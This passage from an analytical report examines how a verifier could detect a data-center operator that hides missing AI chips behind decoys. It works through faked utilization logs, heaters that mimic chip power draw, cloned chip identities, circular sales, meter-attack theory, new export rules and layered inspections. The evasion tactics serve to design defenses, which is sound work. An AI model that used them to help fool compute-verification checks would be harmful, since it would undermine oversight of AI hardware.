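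As with the job log, an operator that declares 60% occupancy or less can pass this test even if it has decoys. At 55%, it needs to have sold only 48.2 million GPU-hours, which 6,000 chips can supply if they are busy 92% of the time. But it is then also claiming that 4,500 chips are free on average, when only about 500 are. To check that claim, the verifier could have someone place an ordinary order for 2,000 chips, starting next week. A company with that many unsold chips would normally accept. An honest operator might refuse because it is holding the chips for a customer whose contract starts soon, but that customer could confirm this. If the operator accepts, the buyer should check the chips' identities, because the operator might fill the order with chips rented from another company.

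### What a GPU-hour cost in late 2026

Checking revenue in dollars also requires a price, and prices vary widely. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of neocloud transactions put the H100 at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026. The median advertised price was $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers.

At $2.74, the invented operator's declared hours would bring in $168 million a year. The same revenue fits several other situations:

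| Chips on site | Occupancy | Price per GPU-hour | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70% | $2.74 | $168 million |
| 10,000 | 54% | $3.53 | $168 million |
| 6,000 | 91% | $3.53 | $168 million |
| 6,000 | 100% | $3.20 | $168 million |

The advertised price is 29% above the transaction price, and the impossible hours are only 14% of the declared total, so a verifier who knows the revenue but not the price can't tell whether the 4,000 chips are there.

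Newer chips add to the uncertainty. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rental prices on November 28 of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The B300 cost 14% more than the B200 that day, but the weekly changes imply a gap of about 27% a week earlier.

At these prices, a B200 earns about three and a half times as much per hour as an H100. If the invented fleet consists of H100s, the 8.8 million impossible hours are worth $24 million at $2.74 each. Fewer than 300 unregistered B200s, rented all year, would earn the same amount. The verifier should therefore ask for the hours billed on each chip model and the price in each contract, along with the total.

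### Why honest revenue and use drift apart

Large customers often reserve chips for a year or more and pay whether or not they use them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes price data for one-year and two-year contracts as well as short-term spot access. Suppose a customer reserves 7,000 of the invented operator's chips for a year but never runs more than 5,000 at once. It pays for 61.3 million GPU-hours and has no reason to notice that the site holds only 6,000 chips. Even when the customer and payments are real, invoices for reserved capacity don't show that the chips exist. The verifier needs to either find out the most chips the customer used at once or ask the customer to start all 7,000 together.

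When a customer prepays, the cash arrives before the computing is done. A customer that prepays for 3,000 H100s for two years at $2.74 per chip-hour pays $144 million at the start. The operator's bank receipts then look as if 6,000 chips were rented around the clock in the first year and none in the second, although 3,000 were rented in both. Company accounts normally spread the revenue over the period of service, which would show $72 million in each year. A verifier therefore has to avoid mixing cash receipts from the bank with revenue from the accounts.

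A company that trains its own models may earn nothing from its chips. Its 7,000 busy accelerators would produce no invoices, or only charges between departments at prices the company sets. The verifier then can't use revenue to check whether the chips are busy, and has to rely on the job log and the physical measurements. An operator with missing chips has a reason to describe some of its sales as internal use.

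Customers on old contracts may also be paying old prices. If rental rates have fallen since they signed, dividing revenue by today's price overstates how many hours they bought. For example, $168 million divided by $2.74 per GPU-hour gives 61.3 million GPU-hours. If customers had agreed to $3.53 when chips were scarce, they bought only 47.6 million, which 6,000 chips could supply. If rates have risen, the same calculation understates the hours and can make an honest operator look short of customers.

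### Records from outside the operator

An operator that can invent a job log can also invent invoices, so billing records are only as reliable as the outside sources that confirm them. Auditors write to customers directly, using addresses they find themselves, and have replies sent directly back to the auditors so that the company under audit can't answer for the customer. A verifier could ask each customer which chip model it rented, how many chips, for which dates, at which site, and how much it paid.

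The verifier doesn't have to contact every customer. If the invented operator has recorded sales of 61.3 million GPU-hours, genuine customers of its 6,000 chips can account for at most 86% of them. If the verifier contacts customers who together account for 90%, at least 2.6 million of the hours it checks must be false sales. The operator then needs someone to lie for it, or a real customer who has paid for hours it didn't use.

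Banks can confirm that payments arrived and who sent them, provided the statements come directly from the bank. Tax filings are useful because the operator has an incentive to report low income to the tax office and high income to the verifier. If the operator shows the verifier $168 million in sales but reported $144 million to the tax office for the same year, it has to explain the difference. A careful operator will file matching figures and pay any extra tax, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than a mismatch.

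The verifier can compare the electricity bill directly with the invoices. With all 10,000 chips in place at 70% occupancy, the invented site uses about 1.33 kilowatt-hours for each GPU-hour billed. If it has only 6,000 chips, keeps them always busy and bills 61.3 million GPU-hours, it uses 0.96 kilowatt-hours for each. A busy chip needs 1.125 kilowatt-hours per hour, including cooling, so 0.96 would be too little even if no chip were ever idle. Lighter work could explain some of the gap, but customers can tell the verifier roughly what they ran.

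Network traffic is a cruder check. The site's internet provider knows how much data went in and out, and real customers have to connect, upload their data and collect their results. A site that bills millions of GPU-hours but has almost no traffic needs an explanation. Traffic volume can't be used to work out how many of the billed hours were genuine, though, because a training job can run for weeks on data that took an afternoon to upload.

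These sources are independent only if the operator doesn't control the people who provide them. A customer's letter is worthless as evidence if the operator's brother owns the customer. The verifier therefore has to find out who owns each large customer, who lends it money and whether it has any business that needs thousands of accelerators.

### Money that travels in a circle

Related companies can fake sales with real bank transfers and very little cash. Suppose the invented operator wants customers for its 8.8 million impossible hours, worth $24 million a year. It pays a maintenance company $2 million for work that nobody does. The maintenance company lends the money to a start-up, which uses it to buy GPU-hours from the operator. If the same people control all three companies and repeat this every month, $2 million in cash produces $24 million in annual sales. Every invoice has a matching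 payment, and the start-up will confirm all the hours it was billed for.

The false maintenance costs also offset the false sales, so the operator shows no extra profit and may owe no extra income tax. It still pays bank fees, perhaps sales tax, and wages for someone to keep the paperwork consistent. These costs are probably small compared with the value of the missing chips.

To detect circular payments, the verifier has to trace where the customer got its funds and where the operator's payments went. A maintenance company with no technicians is suspicious, as is a start-up that spends $24 million on computing but has no product or engineers. Tracing these payments may require bank records from several countries. A regulator might get them through the courts or from another government, but a chipmaker generally can't.

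Circular payments aren't always dishonest. A cloud company may invest in a start-up that then spends the money renting the company's chips. This inflates the demand that outsiders see, but the start-up does use the hardware. To distinguish such a start-up from a sham customer, the verifier has to check whether the chips ran the customer's jobs.

### How outsiders caught Luckin Coffee

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain whose shares traded in New York, provides a well-documented example of fabricated sales. In December 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the company with inventing more than $300 million in retail sales between April 2019 and January 2020. According to the SEC's complaint, Luckin used related parties to create false purchases, and employees hid them by inflating expenses by more than $190 million, building a fake operations database, and altering accounting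 and bank records. Luckin agreed to pay a $180 million penalty without admitting or denying the charges.

So the false sales had customers, costs, a database and bank records to support them. A verifier who only compared Luckin's own documents might have found them consistent.

The SEC says the fraud came to light during the annual external audit. But outsiders had already challenged the sales figures by counting customers. In January 2020, the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bets against companies it considers overvalued, circulated an anonymous report based on more than 11,000 hours of video from Luckin's shops and over 25,000 receipts. The report estimated that Luckin had overstated the number of items sold per shop by at least 69% in the third quarter of 2019 and 88% in the fourth. Luckin denied the allegations at first, then announced in April that an internal investigation had found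 fabricated sales.

Like a power meter on a data center, the shop videos measured activity without relying on the company's books. Luckin's critics had easier access, though, because anyone can sit in a coffee shop and count cups, while a server hall is locked. Data center activity is also easier to fake. The operator of a decoy fleet can run heaters to draw the power its invoices imply, whereas Luckin would have had to fill hundreds of shops with fake customers.

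### What the November 2026 rules require

For years, US export controls gave data centers little reason to record who owned their customers. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A data center could therefore rent chips to a company in a country where the chips couldn't lawfully be sold.

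The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and narrows that freedom. Exporters now need a license if they have "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing to certain companies. Those companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

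The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Its owner or operator, or whoever transfers the chips, then has to get a license. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one if they want to continue serving them.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 7.6% of the invented fleet. Data centers that share their work over a network count together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites.

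Since the threshold refers to processing power, a monthly bill in GPU-hours isn't enough to check it. A bill for 547,000 GPU-hours could cover 760 H100s rented for a 30-day month or 7,600 rented for three days. An operator that wants to show it stayed below the threshold needs records of how many chips of each model its restricted customers could use at once. A verifier would want the same records for the impossible-hours test.

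Separately, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS says the risk of diversion is unacceptable. All but Brazil appear in the known smuggling cases or the Megaspeed dispute. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements.

BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. In its summary of the rule, BIS doesn't mention comparing customer records with utilization, electricity use or the number of chips on the site.

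Someone could still make the comparison. The rule amends several parts of the export regulations, including the one on recordkeeping, and those regulations already require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years and produce them when BIS asks. BIS could also make access to meters and invoices a condition of a license. A January 2026 rule on sales of H200-class chips to China, published in the Federal Register, set a precedent by making approval depend on the buyer checking its customers' identities and blocking unauthorized remote access.

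For now, the relevant data are scattered. Nvidia holds the Fleet Intelligence readings, the data center holds the customer contracts, the electricity company holds the meter records, and customs and tax offices hold the rest. BIS says it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion, which might persuade some governments to share their customs and tax data. Investigators' own files are now in dispute too. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats want records on the Singapore investigation and are examining whether US officials mishandled it.

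### Real customers who need a license

Suppose a Singapore company rents 2,000 of the invented operator's H100s. It pays on time, uploads real data, trains a useful model and answers the verifier's letter truthfully, and its bank confirms the payments. Every check in this section would correctly show a genuine sale. But if the company's ultimate parent is in Beijing, the operator needs a license, because 2,000 H100s have a TPP of about 32 million.

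The verifier therefore has to check ownership even when the hours and payments match, and ownership can be hard to trace. Parker Poe (2026), another law firm, describes the difficulties of applying the Affiliates Rule, a separate BIS rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. BIS had suspended that rule until November 2026. Parker Poe says no commercial screening tool could add up the stakes that owners on different blacklists hold in the same company. It adds that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions might also forbid a supplier to collect the ownership data BIS wants. The remote-access rule has a simpler test, based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, but a supplier still has to trace ownership through any shell companies and nominee owners to find that parent.

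A customer can also rent through a reseller. The rule covers "indirect" access, so the operator has to ask who uses the chips as well as who pays for them. If a reseller buys 2,000 chips' worth of computing and divides it among fifty clients, the operator's invoices list only the reseller. The reseller's contracts would identify the clients, and the operator could make access to those contracts a condition of the sale.

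No customer needs this license to run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show people. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent thousands of chips for its recommendations without the license and then train a language model on them. The invoice would be the same either way, so the operator would have to check what the chips were running.

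## Combining the checks against an operator who fakes several at once

An operator that inflates its invoices but leaves its electricity bill unchanged is easy to catch. A careful operator would choose a false story first, then make the telemetry, electricity, heat, job log and invoices all fit it. Power grid engineers have studied a similar problem. They infer the grid's state from many meters, some of which may be broken or hacked, and have worked out when false readings can agree with one another.

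### How a control center finds a bad meter

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the equation that grid control centers use:

z = Hx + e

The list x holds the unknown quantities that describe the true state of the system, z holds the meter readings, and e holds the measurement errors. The matrix H is a table of numbers showing how strongly each reading responds to each unknown.

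A grid has more meters than unknowns, so the readings partly check each other. The control center finds x̂, the state that fits the readings best, and multiplies it by H to get the readings that this state would produce. Subtracting these from the actual readings leaves the residual, z − Hx̂. An alarm sounds if

‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The bars stand for the overall size of the residual, and the engineers set the threshold τ based on how many false alarms they can tolerate.

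The test works on the invented fleet if the lie is crude. Suppose the operator's meters show the declared 7.44 MW for the computing equipment, but the verifier's heat meters show 5.4 MW. If typical errors are 2% for electricity and 5% for heat, the combined error is about 0.31 MW. The gap of 2.04 MW is 6.6 times the combined error, and a threshold of 2.6 times would flag only 1% of honest comparisons.

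### Lies that leave the residual unchanged

Now suppose that an attacker adds a false amount to each reading. Call the list of these amounts a. Liu and colleagues showed that the residual test can't detect the attack if

a = Hc

where c is any false change to the state that the attacker wants the control center to believe in. The proof is short. The control center receives z + Hc instead of z. Its best-fit formula is linear, so its estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

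(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before. If the true readings would have passed, the false ones pass too. The test looks for readings that no possible system would produce, and these readings describe a system that could exist.

With m readings and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 readings can always construct a lie of this kind. In the largest grid that Liu and colleagues simulated, with 1,122 readings and 299 unknowns, that number is 824. But an attacker who could choose which meters to control needed only four, because most meters in a grid respond to just a few nearby unknowns. Setting a particular unknown to a chosen false value took ten meters or fewer in most cases.

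The attacker has to know H and be able to alter readings before they reach the control center. A longer version of the paper, Liu (2011), concludes that such practical constraints strictly limit these attacks and that the attacks pose no immediate threat to grids. This is less reassuring for data centers. Unlike someone attacking a grid, who usually has to break in, a dishonest operator owns the site, knows its equipment better than the verifier does, and writes many of the readings itself.

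The 2011 version also covers an attacker who controls too few meters to make the false readings fully consistent. Such an attacker can still keep an error below the alarm threshold, but only up to a fixed size. In chip verification, that size can be large. If the verifier tolerates a 10% error on 7.44 MW, the operator can misstate power by up to 744 kW without triggering an alarm. An idle chip and its share of the server draw only 380 W, so the operator could claim almost 2,000 idle chips that it doesn't have.

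Liu and colleagues describe the attack but don't offer a defense. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) shows that protecting a basic set of measurements, meaning n independent readings where n is the number of unknowns, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. An attacker can't change a protected reading, so Hc must be zero there. If the defender protects n independent readings, this is only possible when c = 0, which means the attacker has falsified nothing. With fewer protected, some nonzero c leaves every protected reading unchanged, and the attacker can adjust the rest to match.

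A large power grid has many possible sets of meters to protect, and *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) gives algorithms for finding the smallest. A data center has few enough unknowns that the smallest set can be found by hand.

### Three unknowns at the invented site

Let b be the number of busy chips on the site and d the number of idle ones, both in thousands. Let ℓ be the load, in megawatts, of everything in the halls other than registered chips and their servers, such as heaters. A real site has some storage and network equipment, which the operator would declare, but this model assumes ℓ is zero at an honest site. A chip counts as busy whether or not anyone wants its results, so the model can detect missing hardware but not real chips running synthetic load.

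The table's first column of figures describes the site with 4,000 chips gone and the other 6,000 always busy. The last column describes the same site with 2.04 MW of heaters added.

| Reading | Depends on | 6,000 chips | As declared | 6,000 chips and heaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in the halls | 0.9b + 0.38d + ℓ | 5.4 MW | 7.44 MW | 7.44 MW |
| Heat removed | 0.9b + 0.38d + ℓ | 5.4 MW | 7.44 MW | 7.44 MW |
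| Registered chips that answer | b + d | 6,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Work verified at the site, in busy chips | b | 6,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Hours billed, in busy chips | b | 6,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |

The operator has to falsify all five readings to support its declaration unless it runs heaters. Heaters bring its actual electricity use and heat output to 7.44 MW, so it only has to falsify the other three readings.

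The formulas for electricity and heat are the same, so a heat meter guards against a false electricity reading but not against heaters. Adding more meters of either kind wouldn't expose the heaters. To do that, the verifier needs a measurement that the heaters don't affect, such as the amount of computing work that it has checked by re-execution and traced to the site.

Only three of the five readings are independent, which is just enough to solve for three unknowns. Following Bobba and colleagues, the verifier has to protect one reading of electricity or heat, the count of chips that answer, and either the verified work or the billed hours. If any of these is unprotected, the operator can lie. For example, suppose it can't falsify the electricity, heat, work or billing readings but has stand-ins for the missing chips. It can declare 60% occupancy, so that its 6,000 real chips account for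 all the declared work and invoices, and have the stand-ins answer as 4,000 idle chips. That many real idle chips would draw 1.52 MW, so the operator runs heaters that draw the same amount. All the jobs and sales are then genuine, and the residual is zero.

A less thorough operator might skip the heaters. The residual would still be zero, because three unknowns can fit these readings exactly. But the solution would be b = 6, d = 4 and ℓ = −1.52 MW, and a heater can't have a negative load. The verifier therefore has to check both the residual and whether the estimated state is physically possible. An impossible state may still have an innocent explanation, such as an operator that switches idle servers off between location checks.

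Another sensor is useful if it responds to the unknowns in different proportions than the existing sensors do. For example, Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside a rack might pick up a chip's clock speed, which a power meter can't measure. They propose this for detecting hidden computation and leave it to future work. Since a heater has no clock, the same antenna might also help tell heaters from chips.

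### False readings and real changes to the site

The operator can falsify a reading, or it can change the site so that a correct reading is misleading. The verifier needs a different response to each.

A forged utilization figure or an altered meter fails as soon as the verifier uses its own trustworthy instrument. Such forgeries cost little, leave nothing in the building to find, and may go undetected for years if nobody checks. The right defense is better instruments, seals and signatures.

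A verifier can't detect a heater by sealing, testing or replacing the power meter, because the heater draws real power and a new meter will show the same 7.44 MW. But a heater takes up space, needs cables, cooling and somebody to switch it on, and costs money every hour. The verifier should therefore inspect the site or use a reading that heaters don't affect.

An operator could route a neighboring tenant's power cable through the meter for its own hall, so that the meter accurately records power used elsewhere. The hall's heat meter would then show less heat than that much power would produce.

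As a second defense, Bobba and colleagues consider measuring some of the unknowns directly instead of inferring them from meters. An inspector at a data center can measure b + d by counting working chips, and ℓ by searching the halls for heaters. Either result can contradict the operator's account even if that account fits every remote reading.

### What the whole fake costs

Running the heaters for the original declaration of 70% takes about 22,300 megawatt-hours a year, including cooling, which accounts for the $2.2 million bill mentioned earlier. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, from a 2023 source, which makes the 4,000 missing chips worth $120 million. That is probably low, since Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip. A year of heating would cost as much as the chips only if electricity reached about $5.40 per kilowatt-hour.

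But a smuggler doesn't gain $120 million, because it had to buy the chips. If it resells them at, say, a 20% mark-up, it gains $24 million. The heaters would cost 9% of that every year. A company that can close soon after the sale pays little of this cost, but one that wants to stay in business and keep importing has to pay it for as long as the verifier keeps checking.

Faking the work can be more expensive. The original declaration includes 1,000 busy chips that don't exist. Renting their 8.8 million GPU-hours from another provider would cost about $24 million a year, so a single year would use up the whole mark-up. The operator can recover most of the money by reselling the hours to real customers as if they came from its own site. The payments would then be genuine and the results correct, and only the location of the work would be false.

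Declaring 60% avoids this expense. The operator then only has to match the heat of 4,000 idle chips, which takes 1.9 MW including cooling and costs about $1.7 million a year. It doesn't have to invent work or sales, but it needs 4,000 working stand-ins.

The table compares the parts of the fake. The last column is an estimate, guided by Baker and colleagues' lists of employees who would know about different violations of an AI treaty.

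| Part of the fake | Yearly cost | Who probably has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization readings | Very little while chips don't sign them | One or two system administrators |
| Identities of 4,000 chips | Unknown, depends on how hard the keys are to extract | Hardware-security specialists and whoever runs the stand-ins |
| Electricity and heat | $1.7–2.2 million, plus the heaters | Electricians, maintenance staff and guards |
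| Work of 1,000 chips | Up to $24 million before resale | Engineers who send the jobs elsewhere |
| Circular sales | Fees, taxes and about $2 million in circulating cash | Owners of the sham companies and a bookkeeper |

The cost of faking chip identities is the most important figure and the hardest to estimate. If one software flaw exposes the keys of every chip, copying 4,000 of them may be quick. If each chip needs days in a laboratory, the operator might do better to leave the chips where they are. The record of security hardware is discouraging. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Without stand-ins for the missing chips, the operator wastes the money spent on faking the other checks, because a random location challenge would reveal that 40% of the fleet doesn't answer. A verifier with a limited budget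 should therefore protect the keys before buying a third or fourth kind of meter.

### How many people have to keep quiet

The electricity bill won't expose an operator that pays it, but an electrician might. Suppose each person who knows about the fake has a 2% chance per year of giving it away, through a tip, a careless message or a quarrel over money. With N such people, the chance that the secret survives t years is

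(1 − 0.02)^(N × t)

Five people would have a 74% chance of keeping the secret for three years, twenty would have a 30% chance, and a hundred would have almost none. The 2% is invented, and the formula treats people as independent, which accomplices are not, because an operator picks them for loyalty and may be able to frighten them. Still, adding people to a conspiracy can hurt it more than adding a few million dollars to its costs. In the Super Micro case, the evidence prosecutors described was mostly messages and camera footage of people working on the replicas.

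Faking each kind of check tends to require different people. An administrator can invent utilization readings alone, but can't install 2 MW of heaters without the maintenance staff noticing, and neither the administrator nor the electricians can arrange sham customers. Removing 500 servers also takes movers, drivers and someone to prepare the shipping papers. Few people have the expertise to extract keys. One researcher whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the number of hardware-security researchers in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could identify most of the leading ones and give them a chance to report.

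Fear of retaliation keeps many witnesses silent, so Baker and colleagues propose that the operator regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier secures. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit wouldn't identify an informant. Paying informants could also help. The SEC awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, and each receives 10% to 30% of the fine that the tip helped bring about. On a $100 million fine for smuggling, the same rule would pay $10 million to $30 million. An operator with a $24 million mark-up couldn't match that offer for twenty people. Rewards also attract false accusations, so the verifier should pay only after confirming the tip independently.

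Interviews can catch people who don't want to talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. At a suspected decoy fleet, inspectors could ask technicians which racks failed last month and who replaced the parts, since a hall of 5,000 busy accelerators without a single repair would be strange. The same paper also proposes funding research into lie detection. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because of its potential for abuse, and written maintenance records seem a better way to test an answer.

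People are a weaker safeguard against decoys than against secret AI projects, the main subject of this literature. The published contributor lists that Baker and colleagues counted name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, while a decoy fleet might need twenty. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs. An AI system could help one person keep thousands of forged log entries and invoices consistent, leaving fewer slips for a verifier to catch. Maintenance staff and guards would be harder to do without.

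### The case for more layers, and the case against

Baker and colleagues argue for layered verification, meaning several largely independent ways of checking the same claim. Layers can also protect each other, because the staff needed to defeat a sensor are potential witnesses. The invented fleet supports this up to a point. An operator that faces only a location check needs stand-ins. Adding trusted meters forces it to buy heaters. Checks on customers and work then force it either to arrange those too or to admit that 4,000 of its chips bring in no revenue, which would weaken its case for permission to import more.

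Multiplying the miss rates of the checks together can greatly understate how often a prepared operator will evade all of them. If each of five checks misses 20% of decoys and the misses are independent, all five together miss only 0.2^5 of them, or about 0.03%. But the misses won't be independent when one operator has planned for all five checks. Much the same preparation might defeat every check, in which case the combined miss rate could be close to that of a single check. Multiplying gives a better estimate for faults and careless cheats.

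The balance also depends on whether the operator is a private company or a state. A private company's electricity utility, bank and tax office are outsiders, so their records count as protected readings. A state may control all three. It can order a utility to confirm a false meter reading, forbid employees to talk, and easily afford $26 million a year. When the operator is a state, it therefore controls nearly every reading in the table unless the verifier installed the instrument and can inspect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly says that classifying chip activity from power use is likely to be difficult against well-resourced states. It argues that physical access can often make up for immature technical methods, and that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras without waiting for new hardware.

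A state might still decide that a decoy isn't worth the trouble. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, of 20.2 million AI chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, and they expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. A state that bought 4,000 of those wouldn't need stand-ins or heaters, and wouldn't have to deceive visiting inspectors. They also write that even a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence, though it would be difficult to conceal. Decoys make most sense for an operator whose chips are already in a registry, such as an intermediary that could get them only by promising to keep them in a particular place. Such an operator is usually a company, and layered checks can hurt companies more than other operators.

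### From remote comparison to unannounced inspection

A verifier can't inspect every site, and most sites that look odd will be honest. It makes sense to begin with cheap steps that cover many sites and to save the expensive ones for the few that remain. Baker and colleagues outline a similar sequence for ambiguous findings under a treaty, running from requests for clarification through focused investigation and more intrusive checks to pauses and penalties. For a registered fleet, the order could be:

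| Step | What the verifier does | What the step decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote comparison | Challenges random chips, then compares the declaration with electricity, heat and billing records | Whether the declared fleet is possible |
| 2. Questions | Asks for an explanation and checks it with a utility, landlord or customer | Whether a mismatch has an ordinary cause |
| 3. Short-notice work | Sends checkable jobs to all the chips at once, or to all those reported as idle | Whether the operator commands that many working chips |
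| 4. Trusted instruments | Installs its own meters in each hall and probes on random chips | Whether the load comes from accelerators |
| 5. Unannounced inspection | Opens servers, reads serial numbers, searches for heaters and interviews staff | Whether the chips are in the building |
| 6. Restrictions | Halts shipments or imposes penalties | Nothing further about the fleet, but it limits the harm |

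An inspection in step 5 can catch an operator that passes step 3 by sending the jobs to missing chips it still controls. The inspectors disconnect one hall from the outside network and give its chips a job from a computer they brought. Unless the hall has a hidden cable or radio link, correct results have to come from inside. Customers would lose service during the test, so it should wait until the less disruptive steps have left a discrepancy unexplained.

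Inspectors can test a random sample instead of every chip. Ten chips are enough if 40% are missing, but if the operator removed only 2%, inspectors would have to test about 150 for a 95% chance of finding a missing chip. Inspectors should pick the serial numbers after they arrive.

Sometimes the verifier should skip steps. Questions warn a dishonest operator and give it time to remove its heaters, prepare replicas or coach its staff, so the verifier should secure meter records and camera footage before asking any. If an operator refuses to open boxes, as Megaspeed reportedly did, an inspection should come next, and shipments can stop in the meantime. Surprise matters more for finding heaters than for finding missing servers, because an operator might wheel a heater out within the hour but would struggle to bring 500 servers back from another country in a day.

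The sequence also misses an operator with a fully consistent fake, because that operator passes the initial remote comparison and a verifier that escalates only after a mismatch would never visit it. The verifier therefore has to inspect some randomly chosen sites where everything agrees. If it inspects 5% of those sites each year, an operator that keeps up its fake for three years has a 14% chance of a visit. To outweigh a $24 million mark-up at those odds, the penalty would have to exceed about $170 million. At 20% a year, the chance of a visit rises to 49%, and a penalty of about $50 million would be enough.
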